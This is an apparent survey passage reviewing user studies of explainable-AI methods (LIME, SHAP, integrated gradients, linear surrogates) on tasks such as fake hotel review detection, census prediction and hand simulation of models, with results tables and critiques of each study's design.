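Hase and Bansal tested LIME on networks and asked participants to do more than spot a fault. They trained one network on film reviews and another on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each LIME explanation showed them five features with their weights, the intercept and the total.

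They compared LIME with four alternatives. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of one word. The prototype method shows a similar training example. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method combines LIME with the other three. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after people saw the explanations, and how people rated the explanations out of 7.

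| Method | Change, reviews | Change, census | Change, forward | Change, counterfactual | Rating, reviews | Rating, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

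The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the next two combine both kinds of data. Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant: LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). On average, one in twenty would pass that threshold by chance if no method worked. Each figure comes from only a handful of people, with a margin of error of roughly 8 to 13 points. LIME's gain on census records is promising but needs to be replicated. LIME could also have a modest effect on reviews that this study was too small to detect.

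Explanations could plausibly help people more with tables than with text. Every census record has the same few attributes, so a person who learns from 16 examples that education raises the prediction can use that on the next record. Each review contains new words, so the weights for earlier words may not help.

In one item from the counterfactual test, the network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and −0.23 to "sucks". The edited review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the positive words, so a reader could guess correctly that the prediction would stay the same. Five of the six people who had LIME or prototype explanations for this item got it right, up from three without them.

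The other review began "A bittersweet film" and praised it as "rich with human events". The edit changed this phrase to "vibrant with devoid events", and the network's prediction flipped to negative. LIME had listed five words with weights below 0.04 and an intercept of 0.91, so nothing in the list suggested that changing a few words would matter. Only 7 of 13 people got this item right across all the methods. LIME fits its weights by removing words from the review, so it had no weight for a new word such as "devoid", though a true linear classifier might well have had one.

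LIME got the highest ratings for both kinds of data, although it clearly helped with only one. Hase and Bansal also checked whether people were more likely to be right about an item when they had rated its explanation highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on census records. Both ranges include zero, so ratings didn't clearly predict accuracy. A designer who chose an explanation by its ratings would have had no assurance that it helped, though this doesn't prove that ratings are worthless.

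### Near the decision boundary

The worked example suggests linear explanations should be least reliable where the network's behaviour changes quickly. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested people on such cases in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*. A small network used five features to sort Boston housing records into low, medium and high prices. The researchers named the features F1 to F5 because participants in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about crime and house prices. Of the 46 participants, all with some background in data science, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations.

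Participants studied three low-price homes with explanations, then answered questions about how the features affected two new ones. With SHAP, the average score was 8.18 for a home far from the decision boundary and 5.55 for one close to it. With LIME, the scores were 5.42 and 6.00, which did not differ significantly. Only one home was tested at each distance, and everyone saw the far one first, so something else about the second home could have caused the drop with SHAP. Most of the people the researchers asked said the first home was harder, but none of those who said this answered every question about the second correctly.

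Participants then predicted the network's output for two homes that it misclassified. They were right in 15 of 44 answers with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME, not much better than choosing among three classes at random. After they saw explanations of other misclassified homes and of homes just across the boundary, the counts rose to 23 and 31. The test reused the same two homes, so some of that gain may come from practice. Adding examples of failure is still sensible, because a local explanation of a typical case doesn't show where the network's behaviour changes.

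The displays were also a problem. In tabular data, LIME turns each number into a range, so its explanation for a low price might be "F1 between 0.26 and 0.36" for one home and "F1 below 0.26" for the next. People found this inconsistent. SHAP's charts changed scale from home to home, which made tiny effects look large.

### Reading a SHAP chart

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested SHAP charts in two experiments with 546 people in total. A plain bar chart shows each feature's score. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the final one. A force plot packs positive and negative scores into one strip. The researchers expected the waterfall and force plots to help people see that the scores add up.

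People answered as many questions correctly with bar charts as with waterfall charts, and did worse with force plots in the first experiment. Redesigned charts in the second experiment brought no clear improvement. Neither experience with charts nor knowledge of AI made the more complex charts more useful.

The most serious mistake had little to do with chart design. When Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of people answered that it would rise or fall. SHAP scores alone don't contain that information. This is true even when the model is linear. Lundberg and Lee showed that, if features are independent, the SHAP score of a feature in a linear model is its weight times the distance of its value from the average:

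score = w × (x − average of x)

SHAP displays each feature's contribution to a prediction, but people read these contributions as weights. Suppose a linear model of house prices gives crime a weight of −2, and a house is in an area where the crime rate is 3 points below average. Crime then contributes −2 × −3 = +6 to the predicted price. A reader who takes the plus sign to mean that more crime would raise the price is wrong, and a list of weights would have shown that more crime lowers it.

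Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants used common sense about housing instead of the chart. Common sense would often give them the right answer about real prices even if they didn't understand the model.

### How people reason from the scores

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the same team as the wine and mushroom experiments, studied how people use LIME and SHAP scores. The team first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five attributes. Some saw signed scores, with bars pointing towards one class or the other. Others saw unsigned scores, which showed only how much each attribute supported the prediction, with negative scores set to zero.

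All the students with signed scores looked at the longest bars, roughly added them up and chose the side with the larger total, which amounts to computing a linear model by eye. Students with unsigned scores used three strategies. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the important attributes. Others guessed which way each attribute pushed the prediction and then added the results. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, which can't work reliably because the scores depend on the attribute values. Several gave up and ignored the explanation.

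The researchers turned these strategies into a computer model of a person with imperfect memory. It stores past cases, recalls recent and similar ones more easily, and forgets those that have faded too far. For the adding strategy, it sums the scores and passes the total through a sigmoid, as logistic regression does. They fitted the model to the answers of 335 online participants, and it closely matched the average accuracy in each condition.

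The fit was weaker for individuals. With signed scores, CoAX predicted people's answers better than a small neural network did, but the neural network scored better on a measure that penalizes extra parameters (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). About 14% of participants seemed to be answering at random. The close match in averages is therefore weak evidence that each person used the reasoning modelled in CoAX.

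People with signed scores on the screen did clearly better than people who never saw an explanation. Much of that advantage probably comes from leakage, since the bars add up to the answer for that case. In simulations with CoAX, accuracy with signed scores peaked after a single training example, as expected if users only had to read the chart.

The trials without explanations are a better test of what people had learned. People who had trained with either kind of score generally did better than those who had trained without any, although the pattern varied among the three datasets. But once the signed bars were gone, only 32% to 65% of participants, depending on the dataset, still seemed to add up remembered effects. The rest fell back on watching a few attributes that seemed to matter, like people who had never seen an explanation.

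## Linear and deep models compared on detecting fake hotel reviews

Two studies compared people who saw explanations of a linear model with people who saw explanations of a deep network. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested how well people could spot fake hotel reviews with each model's help. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict and change the models' outputs. Both studies drew on the same collection of reviews and used BERT as the deep network, so their results for deep networks come from a 2018 model.

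### Reviews of hotels nobody visited

The collection has 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes written by Mechanical Turk workers, who had to imagine a stay at a hotel they had never visited. People are bad at telling the two apart. Arora and colleagues put human accuracy at about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models do much better than people because they pick up small habits of wording. The fake reviewers tended to write about husbands and vacations, while real guests mentioned the bathroom, the floor and the location. The word "Chicago" is a strong sign of a fake, apparently because people imagining a stay name the city instead of particular places in it.

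Detecting fake hotel reviews is one of Chen and colleagues' discovery tasks. People usually don't know whether a review is fake, so they can't predict the model's answer well just by giving the true one, as they can with film reviews.

### Three kinds of highlight

Lai, Liu and Tan compared linear and deep models in the last of their three experiments. They trained a linear SVM with one weight per word, which was right on 86.3% of new reviews, and BERT, which was right on 90.9%. Each of their 480 participants judged 20 reviews as genuine or fake. Every review had ten highlighted words, with darker shades for more important words.

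| Highlights | Where the scores came from | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | The words in the review with the largest weights, positive or negative | Green for genuine, red for fake |
| BERT with LIME | A sparse linear model fitted near that review | Green for genuine, red for fake |
| BERT attention | The average attention of 12 heads in the last layer | One colour |

For each kind of highlight, there were two groups of 80 people, one of which first took a tutorial with ten practice reviews. In the tutorial, participants guessed whether each review was fake, then saw the true answer, the model's prediction and the highlighted words. A program had picked the practice reviews so that important words would come up again a few examples later. Nobody saw the model's prediction during the 20 test reviews.

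People did best with the SVM's weights, worse with LIME's explanation of BERT and worst with BERT's attention. The order was the same with and without the tutorial, and every difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The kind of highlight accounted for about 13% of the variation in people's scores (η² = 0.13), and the tutorial for about 5% (η² = 0.049). Of the people who took the SVM tutorial, 85% called it useful, a significantly higher share than for either BERT tutorial.

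The less accurate model helped people more. Lai, Liu and Tan had registered this prediction in advance, and they describe the result as a trade-off between a model's complexity and its interpretability. The ranking is reliable because participants were randomly assigned, with 80 in each group. But even after the tutorial, participants were only about 70% accurate, and would have done much better by copying either model. The experiment also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether BERT's highlights were better than none.

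### What the colours give away

The low scores with attention may be due more to colour than to BERT. In their second experiment, Lai, Liu and Tan used only the SVM, gave all 480 participants a tutorial, and varied the help people received on the test reviews. Unsigned highlights, which showed the SVM's ten most important words in shades of blue, were not significantly better than no help (p = 0.67). Signed highlights, which showed the same words in red and green, raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%.

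Even a linear model's words were of little use, then, when people couldn't see whether each one counted toward "fake" or "genuine". Attention highlights can't show this, because attention weights have no sign. That is a fair criticism of attention maps, but it doesn't mean that deep networks are harder to understand than linear models.

Signed highlights create a different problem by partly revealing the model's prediction. In one review that the SVM classified as fake, the red words were "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and the green words were "on", "that" and "very". A reader who counts seven red words and three green ones can guess the SVM's prediction, which is usually right. An earlier study by Lai and Tan, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), used unsigned highlights on these reviews "to avoid revealing predicted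 labels".

If the colours help people by revealing the model's prediction, then showing the prediction as well should add little. Lai, Liu and Tan did find that people who saw both were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only signed highlights. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) instead tested adding highlights to the prediction. All 178 participants saw a linear SVM's prediction for each hotel review, and most also saw highlighted words chosen by LIME. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those who saw highlights and those who saw only the prediction.

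The two results fit Chen and colleagues' theorem that people who have no intuitions about a task and already know the model's prediction learn nothing more about the correct answer from an explanation. But Reingold and colleagues deliberately chose reviews on which the SVM was wrong 8 times out of 20, so people could gain little by following it.

Some people did better than the SVM, which they couldn't have done by copying it. In the second experiment, 8.1% of the participants who had signed highlights beat the SVM on their 20 reviews, compared with 0.4% of those in the first experiment, who had no help during the test. Luck could explain a good part of this, because with only 20 reviews each, someone who is right 70% of the time will occasionally beat a model that is right 86% of the time.

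Leakage doesn't easily explain why the SVM's weights helped participants more than LIME's explanation of BERT, since both displays coloured words red and green. If both had revealed their model's predictions equally well, BERT's should have helped more, because BERT was more accurate. But LIME's colours may have revealed less. In Hase and Bansal's "bittersweet film" example, nearly all of LIME's total was in the intercept, which coloured words don't show. Lai, Liu and Tan never asked participants to guess a model's prediction, so nobody knows how much each display revealed.

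The experiment measured how accurately people did the task, not how well they understood the model. The SVM's weights summarize what separates fake from genuine reviews across the whole training set, while LIME's weights describe how BERT behaves near one review. People could therefore learn more about fakes from the SVM's words even if they understood both models equally badly.

### Words that change from review to review

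The SVM's highlights may also have been easier to learn from because they were more consistent. The SVM gives "Chicago" the same weight towards "fake" in every review, whereas LIME's weight for the word can change from one review to the next.

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the top words that different models and methods gave for the same text. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of different words in both lists together. One of their examples is a restaurant review that praises the chicken burrito. The ten words with the largest SVM weights and the ten with the highest BERT attention scores have only "quick" in common, a similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. BERT's attention and LIME's explanation of BERT also share only one word, "enough". The SVM's weights and LIME's explanation of the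 SVM share five words, a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

This review is fairly typical. Across the restaurant, film and hotel reviews, a linear SVM and a model built from decision trees had important words more similar to each other's than to a deep network's. Different explanation methods usually produced less similar lists of important words for a deep network than for the simpler models. For BERT on the hotel reviews, the lists were little more similar than random ones would be. Two models did not reliably share more important words when they gave the same answer than when they gave different answers.

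Lai, Cai and Tan also counted how often each word made the top ten across a whole set of texts. The SVM picked the same words repeatedly, while the deep networks spread their choices over more words, which the paper measures as higher entropy. A person who reads ten practice reviews would therefore see the same words more often with the SVM, and Lai, Liu and Tan gave this as one reason for expecting the SVM to do better.

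Seeing the same words recur could plausibly make linear models' explanations easier to understand, but neither paper tested this. An experiment could show people equally accurate highlights that differ only in how often the same words recur. LIME also produced more similar word lists across models than the models' built-in scores did, so some of the variety in the words comes from the explanation method rather than the network.

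### Guessing the output and editing the review

Arora and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They trained a logistic regression, with one weight per word, and BERT. The two models were almost equally accurate on the hotel reviews, at 87.8% and 89.8%. They divided 173 participants into seven groups of about 25, and each person worked on 30 reviews in a session of about 90 minutes.

For each review, participants first guessed whether the model would label it "genuine" or "fake". They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its prediction and, if possible, change the prediction. The prediction and confidence updated as they typed. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't change what the review said about the hotel. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the model's response to about 225 different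 texts.

Participants practiced on twenty of the reviews and were tested on ten, with one test review after every two practice reviews. This order was meant to reduce the forgetting that Hase and Bansal's participants had complained about. Participants saw explanations only during practice, after they had guessed, so the explanations couldn't give the answer away. The table shows average results, with the reduction in confidence in percentage points.

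| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Confidence reduced, practice | Confidence reduced, test | Predictions flipped, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, its weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
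| BERT, weights of a linear student | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, linear student plus cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. People who had seen the logistic regression's weights on 20 reviews, and had tried out hundreds of edits, predicted its output barely better than chance. This weakens the claim that linear models are inherently interpretable. The weights were exact, but they were spread over a large vocabulary, and participants had to remember them.

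The result is weaker than it looks, however, because the accuracy figures cover all 30 reviews, including guesses from the start of the session, before anyone had seen an explanation. Those early guesses would dilute any learning. The margins of error are also wide. For the logistic regression, the effect of seeing the weights could range from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 6.7.

### Did the linear weights help with editing?

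While people could see the logistic regression's weights, they reduced its confidence by 21.3 points, compared with 8.0 without the weights, and flipped 36.7% of its predictions, compared with 8.2%. Some improvement was to be expected, since the highlights marked the words that produced the prediction.

In the test, which had no highlights, most of this advantage disappeared. People who had practised with the weights reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for those who hadn't, and both groups flipped about the same number of predictions. Arora and colleagues write that the difference in confidence is statistically significant, with p below 0.05. But their table of estimated effects marks p only as below 0.1, and gives an effect of 2.9 points with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero. The table is more specific, so the result is best read as weak evidence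 that people learned something from the weights.

The logistic regression's figures also can't be compared directly with BERT's. As with the film-review classifier, removing a word changes the probability a lot when the model is unsure and very little when it is nearly certain. If one model was usually more certain than the other, equally good edits would have changed their probabilities by different amounts. Each group should therefore be compared with the people who edited reviews for the same model without explanations.

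### Why LIME and integrated gradients didn't carry over

Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method that needs access to the inside of a network. It starts from a reference input, such as a blank text, and moves in a straight line to the real input. Along the way, it measures how fast the output changes with each feature. The score of feature i is

score = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (r + t(x − r)) dt

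where F is the network's output, x the real input and r the reference, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the line. A word can't be half present in a text, but a network represents it as a list of numbers, and these can be scaled.

Suppose the network that gave "not good" a probability of 0.1 outputs 0.5 + 0.4g − 0.2n − 0.6gn, where g and n are the amounts of "good" and "not". Along the straight line from the blank text to "not good", both amounts equal t, rising from 0 to 1. The rate of change for "good" is 0.4 − 0.6t, which averages +0.1, and for "not" it is −0.2 − 0.6t, which averages −0.5. These scores match SHAP's, so they would mislead an editor about "good" in the same way. In a linear model, each word's rate of change equals its weight at every point, so the score is exact.

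During practice, people who saw integrated gradients explanations lowered BERT's confidence by 16.5 points, significantly more than the 10.7 points without an explanation. In the test, the figures were 10.4 and 9.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. LIME didn't help significantly during practice, and people who had practised with it did slightly worse in the test than those who had practised without an explanation, though this too could be due to chance.

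With LIME, 67% of the time, the first word participants replaced in a review was among the fifth of its words highlighted most strongly, a higher rate than with any other method. But changing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than changing those highlighted by integrated gradients, so participants who followed LIME were often changing the wrong words.

### A linear student of BERT

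The best results came from explaining BERT with a linear model. Arora and colleagues collected another 13,700 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, recorded BERT's prediction for each and trained a linear "student" model to reproduce those predictions. The student is a global surrogate, with one fixed weight per word. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this figure may overstate how well it imitates BERT. Most of those reviews were presumably genuine, and if BERT usually classified them as genuine, the student could often agree without having learned much about how BERT classifies fakes.

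One group saw words in each practice review highlighted by the student's weights. Another group saw these highlights plus a list of cue words, the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. In the test, the group with only highlights reduced BERT's confidence by 14.9 points. The estimated improvement from the highlights was 5.0 points, but its interval, −0.7 to 10.7, includes zero. The group that also saw the cue words reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 points. Their estimated improvement was 14.3 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

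Cue words probably helped because they showed people what to add. Highlights mark only words already in the review, so they suggest what to delete. Someone who remembers a list of words that BERT associates with genuine reviews can add one to the text. The list wasn't on the screen during the test, yet about 18% of people's insertions in the test contained a cue word.

The same people were no better at guessing BERT's answers than the group without explanations (55.7% correct against 57.1%). They had learned how to move the model's output in one direction, but not how to predict the output before any edits. In the four-word film classifier, for example, a person who knows only that "enjoyable" has a positive weight can lower a review's score by deleting the word, but needs all the weights to work out the total. Arora and colleagues prefer the editing task because it can detect this partial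 knowledge. But since partial knowledge can be enough to succeed at editing, their 23.6 points are weaker evidence of understanding than they might seem.

### Linear model, global explanation or consistent list?

In the editing task, people did best when BERT made the decision and a linear model explained it. A rough linear imitation of BERT, shown with a list of cue words, improved their edits by about 14 points compared with no explanation. When logistic regression made the decision, showing its exact weights improved their edits by about 3 points. These results run against the usual argument for linear models, which implies that people will do best when a linear model makes the decision.

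The study shows that people can benefit from a linear explanation even when the model making the decision isn't linear. It doesn't show that BERT is easier to manipulate than logistic regression. Nobody who edited the logistic regression got a list of its top words, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the explanation. Such a list might have helped them just as much, or more, since it would have described the model exactly.

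The clearest gain came from a global explanation, but Arora and colleagues tested global cues only from the linear student. A designer could make a word list for BERT by averaging LIME's weights over thousands of reviews. If that list worked just as well, the gain would be due to global explanations in general.

Consistency could explain the results in both studies. The SVM and the linear student each give a word the same weight in every review, and both did better than LIME, which doesn't. Signs also matter, because people gained nothing from unsigned highlights even when they came from a linear model. The most likely common cause is therefore a fixed, signed list of words, and a linear model is the easiest way to get one. Using the linear student's weights in the task of spotting fakes would test this. If they helped people as much as the SVM's weights did, the advantage would come from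 the list rather than the model that makes the decision.

### Later studies of the same reviews

Later researchers have reused these reviews but have not settled the question. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) followed the design of Lai, Liu and Tan but compared four explanations that all came from linear models. It left out BERT, citing the earlier finding that simple models make better tutorials.

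Their paper shows how much the display of a linear model matters. Their logistic regression uses short patterns that can overlap as features. For "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", the positive word "better" adds 1.2, "hot sausages" adds 0.5, "nothing" subtracts 0.4, and "nothing" followed by a positive word subtracts another 0.9. With an intercept of −0.1, the total is 0.3, so the model classifies the sentence as positive. A plain list of contributions puts "better" first, even though the two patterns with "nothing" together subtract 1.3, which is more than "better" adds.

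Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni proposed a display that combines the scores of overlapping patterns. On clothing reviews, its phrase scores had a correlation of up to 0.69 with people's own judgments, compared with 0.53 for the plain list. This tests plausibility, but both displays came from the same linear model, so it doesn't compare linear models with deep ones.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) used BERT with LIME and had no linear model for comparison. The researchers asked some of their 234 participants to correct misleading highlights in a training exercise meant to teach them when to trust the model, but participants relied on it less.

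*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) is the closest follow-up with newer language models. It tested four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on classifying the Chicago reviews without any training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. They labelled most reviews genuine, and the best of them caught fewer than half of the fakes. A logistic regression trained on more than a thousand of the labelled reviews did far better, with an F1 score of 0.88 against the language models' average of 0.48. That training gave it an advantage, and stronger language models have appeared since.

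Qu and colleagues focused more on how people interpret a linear model's words. They refitted the logistic regression ten times on different parts of the data and took the 25 most predictive words for each class. Only 16 words for genuine reviews and 14 for fakes were in the top 25 all ten times, so even a linear model's top words depend on the data used to fit it. They then used the language models to generate possible explanations for why these 30 words were predictive. For "hotel", "Chicago" and "millennium", the proposed explanation was that fake reviews use general terms and well-known place or brand names.

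In a study with 220 people, those who saw such descriptions were significantly better at spotting fakes on their own than those who saw only the predictive words. Qu and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had used the logistic regression's highlights. The words alone had confused all eight, and they tended to invent reasons for the highlights. All 12 students who learned from highlighted examples in Lai, Liu and Tan's laboratory had made the same complaint. One simply memorized that "my husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive.

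Knowing that the word "Chicago" signals a fake review helps only with hotels in Chicago. When Qu and colleagues tested a logistic regression trained on the Chicago reviews on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, it was right 74% of the time. Adding a score for how well each review fitted the described patterns raised this to 78%. A person who understood why fake reviewers name the city could also adjust to other cities, but the weight on "Chicago" doesn't show why they do it.

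None of these later studies compared explanations of a current language model with a linear model's weights, so the direct evidence on hotel reviews still comes from work on BERT. The fake reviews are also dated, because people wrote all of them and a fake review today may well come from a language model. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor leading language models could tell machine-written product reviews from real ones. The words that helped identify human-written fake reviews of Chicago hotels may be little help in detecting machine-written ones.

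## Linear and deep models compared on other tasks

The hotel-review experiments used a network that nobody could work through by hand, so participants saw only words and scores derived from it. But a person can calculate the output of a very small network on paper, as they can with a linear model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people do this.

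### Running the models by hand

Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The data were artificial and the features had names like "a" and "b", so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For the logistic regression, the screen listed each multiplication and addition with a blank for the answer. For the network, the screen repeated this layout for every unit, with one page per layer.

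Participants first worked out whether the model would output "yes" or "no" for one input. They then predicted its output after a small change to that input, such as a = −89 instead of a = −85. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Slack and colleagues compare this to the work of a defence lawyer, who may want to check that a client's risk score is right and argue about how a different fact would change it.

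The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the first input, people did not do significantly better with logistic regression than with the network. On the changed input they did, and with the network they did no better than chance. People did clearly better with trees than with either of the other models.

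The score of 64% for logistic regression is low, since correct arithmetic would have given 100%. If everyone who didn't do the arithmetic correctly guessed, and was right half the time, only about 27% of people calculated the answer. The same reasoning gives about 54% for trees. The layout for logistic regression probably lowered its score by adding a step that the trees didn't have. People were told to compute 1/(1 + 2.7^−total) and check whether the result was above 0.5, although they could have just checked whether the total was above zero.

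In a 2024 user study, Dervovic, Lecue and colleagues found that even skilled participants couldn't reliably reproduce the output of small logistic regressions from the models' weights, so poor arithmetic among online workers may not fully explain the problem either.

### Counting the operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that would apply to any model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to get from the input to the answer, including both arithmetic and true-or-false checks. In a decision tree, each branch takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a cut-off. The end of the path takes two more. A path with five branches therefore needs 17 operations, and one with ten needs 32.

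People took longer as the number of operations rose, whichever model they were using, but accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The operation counts for logistic regression and for the networks didn't overlap, so the study can't show whether the networks were hard because of the type of model or because they needed more operations. People had particular trouble with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one. The researchers also planned to use data with ten features but dropped the idea when people in a pilot took too long, so the largest linear model had only five features.

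The number of multiplications in a prediction is more useful than the model's total size for judging how hard that prediction is to check. The network in the paper's example has only two inputs but needs 18 multiplications, while a linear classifier with 50,000 weights might need only a dozen to classify a short review.

But Slack and colleagues' test measures whether people can carry out a calculation with all of a model's numbers in front of them. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) makes this objection to the apartment-price experiments, arguing that simulating a linear model is simple multiplication and so the results don't generalize to complex models. Nobody could do the calculation for BERT, so the linear model would win by default, and the result wouldn't show whether a good explanation of BERT could help people predict what it does.

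### A placebo explanation

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested the assumption that simpler models are more interpretable. They showed 796 online workers pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model in each pair would be more accurate on new listings. They had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. When they tested both on New York listings, the New York model was more accurate.

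For each of ten listings, people saw both models' predictions and errors, and a bar chart of the features each model relied on most. All four groups saw the same style of chart. Two groups saw the weights of linear models fitted with ridge regression or the lasso. A third saw SHAP scores for a black box that the paper doesn't identify. The fourth, a "placebo" group, saw random numbers presented as an explanation, to show how well people do when a chart looks informative but isn't.

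The researchers also used two versions of the data, one with 19 numerical features and one with eight more, most of them categories such as the type of room. The table shows how often people chose the better model and the difference between the two models' accuracy scores on New York listings.

| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features | Accuracy gap, 19 features | Accuracy gap, 27 features |
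|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | – | – |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

On the longer feature list, people given random numbers as a placebo did better than people given the weights of either linear model. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group chose whichever model had the smaller error on each listing, although the instructions warned against this. That rule gives the right answer for six of the ten listings in the longer version and five of ten in the shorter one, which almost exactly matches the placebo group's scores. People given ridge weights would have done better if they had ignored the weights and followed the rule.

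After adjusting for differences between people and listings, Dinu and colleagues found that ridge weights worked best on the shorter list and worst on the longer one, while SHAP worked best on the longer one. They found no sign that the number of features shown made a difference, although it had mattered for simulating apartment prices. The listing people saw usually mattered more than the explanation they got.

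The experiment is poor evidence that SHAP beats linear weights, because the difference in accuracy between the two models being compared wasn't the same for both methods. With 19 features, the two ridge models were almost equally accurate, so participants had little difference to detect. With 27 features, the gap between the SHAP pair was more than twice the gap between the ridge pair, which may have made the better model easier to identify. The placebo result is more useful, because it shows that people can score 60% with a chart that contains no information.

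Meaningless "placebo" explanations may also do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites a study of 60 people in which such explanations made it harder for participants to judge how well a system performed.

### Two explanations of one linear model

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measured people's speed as well as their accuracy. They asked online workers to sort book descriptions into nine categories and to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some texts had no highlights, and others had three words highlighted in yellow to explain a model's prediction, which the workers never saw.

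Their study used only logistic regression, so it did not compare linear models with deep ones, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that linear models are easier to understand. One set of highlights came from LIME, which fits a new surrogate model to each text. The other came from COVAR, which scores words once for the whole collection, using the activation patterns that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had proposed for brain recordings. A word scores highly if it tends to appear when the model's output is high.

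| Highlights | Books, accuracy | Books, seconds per text | Films, accuracy | Films, seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 8.7 | 78.0% | 8.9 |
| LIME | 64.5% | 8.1 | 81.7% | 7.2 |
| COVAR | 65.9% | 8.1 | 84.5% | 6.7 |

To combine speed and accuracy, Schmidt and Biessmann divided the information in people's answers by the time they took:

information transfer rate = I(person's answers, model's answers) / average time

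Here I is the mutual information, measured in bits. It is zero if the person's answers are unrelated to the model's, and one bit if they match perfectly on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common. They also calculated the rate using the true answers in place of the model's. For film reviews, 84.5% accuracy corresponds to about 0.38 bits, and dividing by 6.7 seconds gives roughly 0.06 bits per second. Without highlights, the rate was 0.028 bits per second.

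This is the basis for the paper's statement that explanations more than doubled productivity. The statement is true when productivity is measured in bits per second, but a manager would probably describe the same result as 25% less time per review and 6.5 points more accuracy.

The ratio of the two rates is above 1 when people's answers carry more information about the model's predictions than about the truth. On film reviews it was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR, so COVAR seems to have led some people to repeat the model's mistakes.

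The way COVAR chose words may explain why one-colour highlights helped with film reviews but not with hotel reviews. COVAR picked words that favoured the class the model had predicted, so a reader who saw "hilarious" and "unforgettable" in yellow could easily guess the prediction. These highlights revealed nearly as much as signed ones. In the hotel-review experiments, the one-colour highlights mixed words for both classes, and few people know whether "Chicago" or "floor" suggests a fake.

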